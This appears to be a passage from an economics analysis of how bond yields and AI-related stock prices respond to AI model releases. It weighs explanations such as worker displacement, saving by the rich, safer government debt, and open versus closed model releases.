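Falling yields could mean that investors now think extinction or the end of scarcity is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones (TIPS) that pay out on the same date. In their model, neither bond has any value to its owner after extinction or the end of scarcity. If the annual chance of such an event falls from 1% to 0.9%, the prices of both 10-year bonds rise by about 1%, so the ratio of their prices does not change.

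Ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS, and the change was at least marginally significant at maturities of nine years and above. A change in beliefs about extinction or post-scarcity cannot be the only cause of the movements in both markets. The relative price of ordinary bonds probably rose because investors expected lower long-run inflation.

This result is limited because inflation expectations and real yields could have fallen for different reasons. The ratio would then change even if beliefs about extinction or post-scarcity explained the whole fall in TIPS yields.

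### How large a change in beliefs the yields imply

Andrews and Farboodi calculated how much beliefs would have to change to explain the average fall in yields, assuming that everyone can insure against every risk. The first two rows of the table give their results. The last two apply the weights from Chen's model to the same fall.

| Change in beliefs | Per release | Over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
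| Lower annual growth in consumption (γ = 2) | 0.049 points | 1.47 points |
| Lower annual chance of extinction or post-scarcity | 0.098 points | 2.93 points |
| Higher annual chance of losing a quarter of consumption (γ = 4) | 0.045 points | 1.4 points |
| Higher annual chance of losing half of consumption (γ = 4) | 0.007 points | 0.2 points |

The first row would remove most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. For the second to be right, investors must have initially put the annual chance of extinction or post-scarcity at 2.9% or higher, unless their estimate rose again between releases. Neither seems plausible to me as the whole explanation.

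Displacement needs a much smaller change in probability if the feared loss is large. Chen's probabilities run from 0.1% to 1% a year, so a total rise of 0.2 points fits within that range, but a rise of 1.4 points does not. This sensitivity is also a weakness of the theory, because if a change of 0.007 points is enough to move yields by ten basis points, displacement could explain almost any movement after the fact.

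The 30-release totals raise another problem, whichever explanation is right, because they require AI to keep surprising investors in the same direction. If releases keep lowering yields, investors should start to expect it, and yields should fall in advance. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of around 4.25%.

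Andrews and Farboodi also considered greater uncertainty about growth. Uncertainty about a permanent growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower interest rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. They found that rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon from 10 to 20 years, and concluded that this kind of uncertainty explains very little of the fall. The finding is consistent with displacement, because the event in Chen's model can happen in any year and can recur, so a higher annual probability lowers the rates for all future years equally.

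### Displaced workers or richer savers

Displacement can explain falling yields only if people who fear for their incomes influence bond prices enough. In Maresca's 2026 model they do, because workers cannot buy risky assets. But large institutions hold much of the actual Treasury market, and it is unclear how far they act on workers' fears.

Caballero's explanation, in which the rich save more as AI makes them richer, does not require anyone to become poorer. The bond data fit this explanation and displacement equally well, but the two have opposite implications for a typical household. The bond manager PIMCO combines two other mechanisms, precautionary saving and better public finances, and argues that AI may lower normal interest rates in the medium term even if it raises long-run growth.

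### Safer government debt

Yields might also fall because AI makes the US government more likely to be able to afford its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig, starts from Congressional Budget Office estimates. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets, while pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages.

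By one estimate, an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. Around 17 AI releases, 10-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. To explain that fall, each release would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points. This figure is rough, since the article that gives the 70-point estimate also puts the effect at 101 basis points. It also depends on Congress not returning the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

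The explanation works best if AI raises taxable incomes across the economy. If AI instead displaced workers and shrank the tax base, good news about AI would make government debt riskier. Investors who fear displacement therefore have less reason to expect safer debt.

Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The price of swaps on five-year US government debt barely moved around the releases, even though five-year yields fell. They also compared corporate and government bond yields. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between the two should have widened on good news, but it widened around the 13 other releases and not the 17 good-news ones. This second test is less clear because news about AI can also change how risky companies are.

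The default swaps are also inconclusive, because they do not insure against inflation, and Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute most of the effect to lower inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds. But yields also fell on TIPS, which protect investors from inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch found that part of this fall remained after they removed the premium for long-term bonds. Safer debt could explain some of the fall in ordinary yields, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in r*.

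### Open and closed models

The companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them only on the companies' terms. Other developers, including Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones. The table shows the change in 30-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

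| | Ordinary Treasury bonds | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | Down 13–18 basis points | Down 7–10 basis points |
| Open releases | Up 11–15 basis points | Up 7–9 basis points |
| Difference | 27–30 basis points | 15–18 basis points |

The difference between open and closed releases is statistically stronger than the rise after open releases. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect on yields was close to zero. The 30-release totals above therefore look doubtful as a measure of how much AI as a whole has changed investors' beliefs.

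Open models were usually less capable than the best closed ones, and many came from China, but neither fact explained the difference in yields. Changes in Metaculus forecasts did not explain it either, although they did matter among the closed releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast date closer, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

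Displacement is a natural explanation. If closed models win, a few companies may keep most of the gains. Open models let other businesses and their customers share those gains, and Björkegren cites research that found open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. In the earlier condition, an open release could raise φ, the fraction of its former share that a household keeps, and so turn a feared loss into an expected gain, which would raise yields. Caballero's mechanism fits too, because closed models would concentrate wealth among people who save a lot.

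Releases of open models could also raise yields for other reasons. Some people think open models are more dangerous because anyone can remove their safeguards, and a higher risk of extinction would raise yields. Open models might also lead many more companies to borrow to build their own systems. A rise in yields is harder to explain if the main effect of AI news is to make public debt safer, because investors would then have to believe that open models damage the government's finances.

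Share prices could help test whether open models move profits away from the leading AI companies. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon fell around open releases relative to closed ones, which is consistent with such a shift. However, the estimates are imprecise, and when Björkegren includes all the releases, the difference turns slightly positive for Google and Amazon.

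### Share prices around releases

Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price responded clearly to releases, whether forecasters took them as good news or bad. This looks like evidence against the hedging theory, which predicts that AI stocks rise when displacement becomes more likely.

The test is too weak to show that, because it could easily miss a response of the size Chen's baseline predicts. In that baseline, a rise in the probability of displacement that lowered yields by ten basis points would raise the whole stock market by about 2% and AI stocks by about 4%. Suppose Nvidia's shares typically move 3% a day and the S&P 500 moves 1%. If the test averaged over 30 separate windows of 60 trading days, random movements would leave a standard error of about 4% for Nvidia and 1.4% for the S&P 500. Its windows overlap, so the real uncertainty is larger.

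Comparing companies removes some of this noise. Chen's model predicts that AI stocks gain about 3% relative to other stocks when yields fall ten points. Borri and colleagues found a similar gain of 1.7% around major releases, though higher expected profits could explain it equally well.

### Average returns on AI stocks

If investors hold AI stocks as a hedge, those stocks should earn less than other stocks on average, but in the data that Borri and colleagues studied, the stocks of the most exposed companies earned far more.

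Little more than two years of data cannot settle the question. Chen's baseline implies that AI stocks should return about 4 percentage points a year less than other stocks as long as no singularity happens. If the difference in returns has a volatility of 25% a year, distinguishing a 4-point average difference from zero with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 150 years of data. Investors' beliefs about the likelihood of a singularity would also have to stay constant throughout that period.

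Bonds and stocks together give a more useful test. In Chen's model, an increase from 0.5% to 1% in the annual probability of displacement could explain high returns on AI stocks, but it would also lower real interest rates by about 1.2 percentage points. By August 2026, however, US 30-year real yields were near their highest in 18 years. Heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies may have hidden the effect of rising fear, but it would have had to outweigh a very large fall in yields. Higher expected profits are a simpler explanation for most of the rise in AI stocks.

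### Which findings separate the theories

| Finding | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Real yields fall when forecasters expect AI sooner | Lower growth, displacement, more saving by the rich | A shared boom or extinction as the main expectation |
| Ordinary bonds gain value relative to TIPS | Any theory that also lowers expected inflation | Beliefs about extinction or post-scarcity as the only cause |
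| Default swaps barely move and TIPS yields fall | Lower growth, displacement, more saving by the rich | Safer public debt as the main cause |
| Yields fall after closed releases and rise after open ones | Displacement, more saving by the rich | Theories in which only the pace of AI progress matters |
| The S&P 500 and Nvidia show no clear response | All of them, given the noise | None |
| AI-exposed stocks earn high returns while real yields rise | Higher expected profits, heavy borrowing | Rising fear of displacement as the main cause |

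Displacement and saving by the rich fit the bond evidence about equally well. More data on yields alone will not distinguish between them, but data on who is saving might. Displacement implies that people who depend on wages save more after good news about AI, while in Caballero's model the extra saving comes from the owners of capital. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at overall saving rates and surveys of inflation expectations and found no support in either for any of the proposed explanations.
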